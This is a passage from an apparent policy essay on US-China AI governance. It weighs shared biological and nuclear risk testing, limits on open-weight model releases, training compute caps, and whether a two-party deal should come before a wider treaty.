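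Shared testing depends just as little on outsiders. A better test for biological or nuclear risks helps American and Chinese developers even if nobody else uses it, and outsiders can adopt it later. According to the Asia Society paper, the US nuclear-security agency has assessed Anthropic's models since April 2024, and developers are sharing the method behind the resulting nuclear safeguards through an industry group. The paper describes biological and nuclear risks as perhaps the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain weapons-related abilities.

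A limit on releases is the most vulnerable to a holdout, but how vulnerable depends on the ability it covers. The best third-country models are well behind on general tests. In hacking, however, Mistral reports a score only 6 points below the best Chinese open model in its comparison. A ban on publishing models with today's open-weight hacking ability might therefore last only months before Mistral matched them. A ban covering abilities that only the strongest closed models have would last longer.

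Whether one holdout undoes a limit on training depends largely on where the two governments set it. No outsider is likely to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the next year or two without American chips, but universities in Switzerland and Abu Dhabi have already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the MIRI draft. The stricter the cap, the more countries have to join for it to work. A cap near the frontier would also need more countries to join over time as training methods improve.

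### For and against starting with two

Andrade makes the most direct case for starting with two parties. He writes that there are so few leading laboratories that the two governments can summon their chief executives by name, and that a rule agreed now would bind in a way it might not in five years. He sees open weights as one of the main reasons the opportunity is closing. Scher and colleagues also start with the two powers, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly.

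MacCarthy and Schonander want a two-party exchange for more modest reasons. They think it could grow over time into a network of specialised regulators from many countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, is a model, though it left out China. They would not let any such forum make binding rules, so it could spread good tests but not stop a holdout.

By the sceptic's own arithmetic, waiting for everyone makes a deal less likely to take effect. If a deal needed twenty governments to sign, and each had a 95 percent chance of signing, the chance that all twenty would sign is 36 percent. With two governments it is 90 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most reluctant member decides for everyone.

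The case against starting with a two-country deal is partly about fairness. The economist Alicia García Herrero complains that Europe has no seat at talks that concern it, and the backers of a middle-power treaty don't want Washington and Beijing to set the terms at all. The other objection is practical, because countries that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it. Washington and Beijing would also be asking those countries for help just when they had the most to gain from staying out.

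Finke assumes a larger founding group of China and the members of NATO. That would include France and Canada, and therefore Mistral and Cohere, but not the Emirates, South Korea or Russia. For a limit on releases, it might be better to ignore existing alliances and invite the few governments whose developers could break it. France, South Korea and the Emirates would come first, and the United States and China have something to offer each of them. Russia would be much harder to persuade, and Sber alone could keep the chance of a release high.

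The two governments can include different countries in different measures. The Asia Society paper predicts a set of overlapping measures, rather than a single treaty, emerging over one to two years or more. The United States and China could run an incident channel by themselves from the start, open their tests to anyone who wants them, and delay a limit on releases until France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to it.
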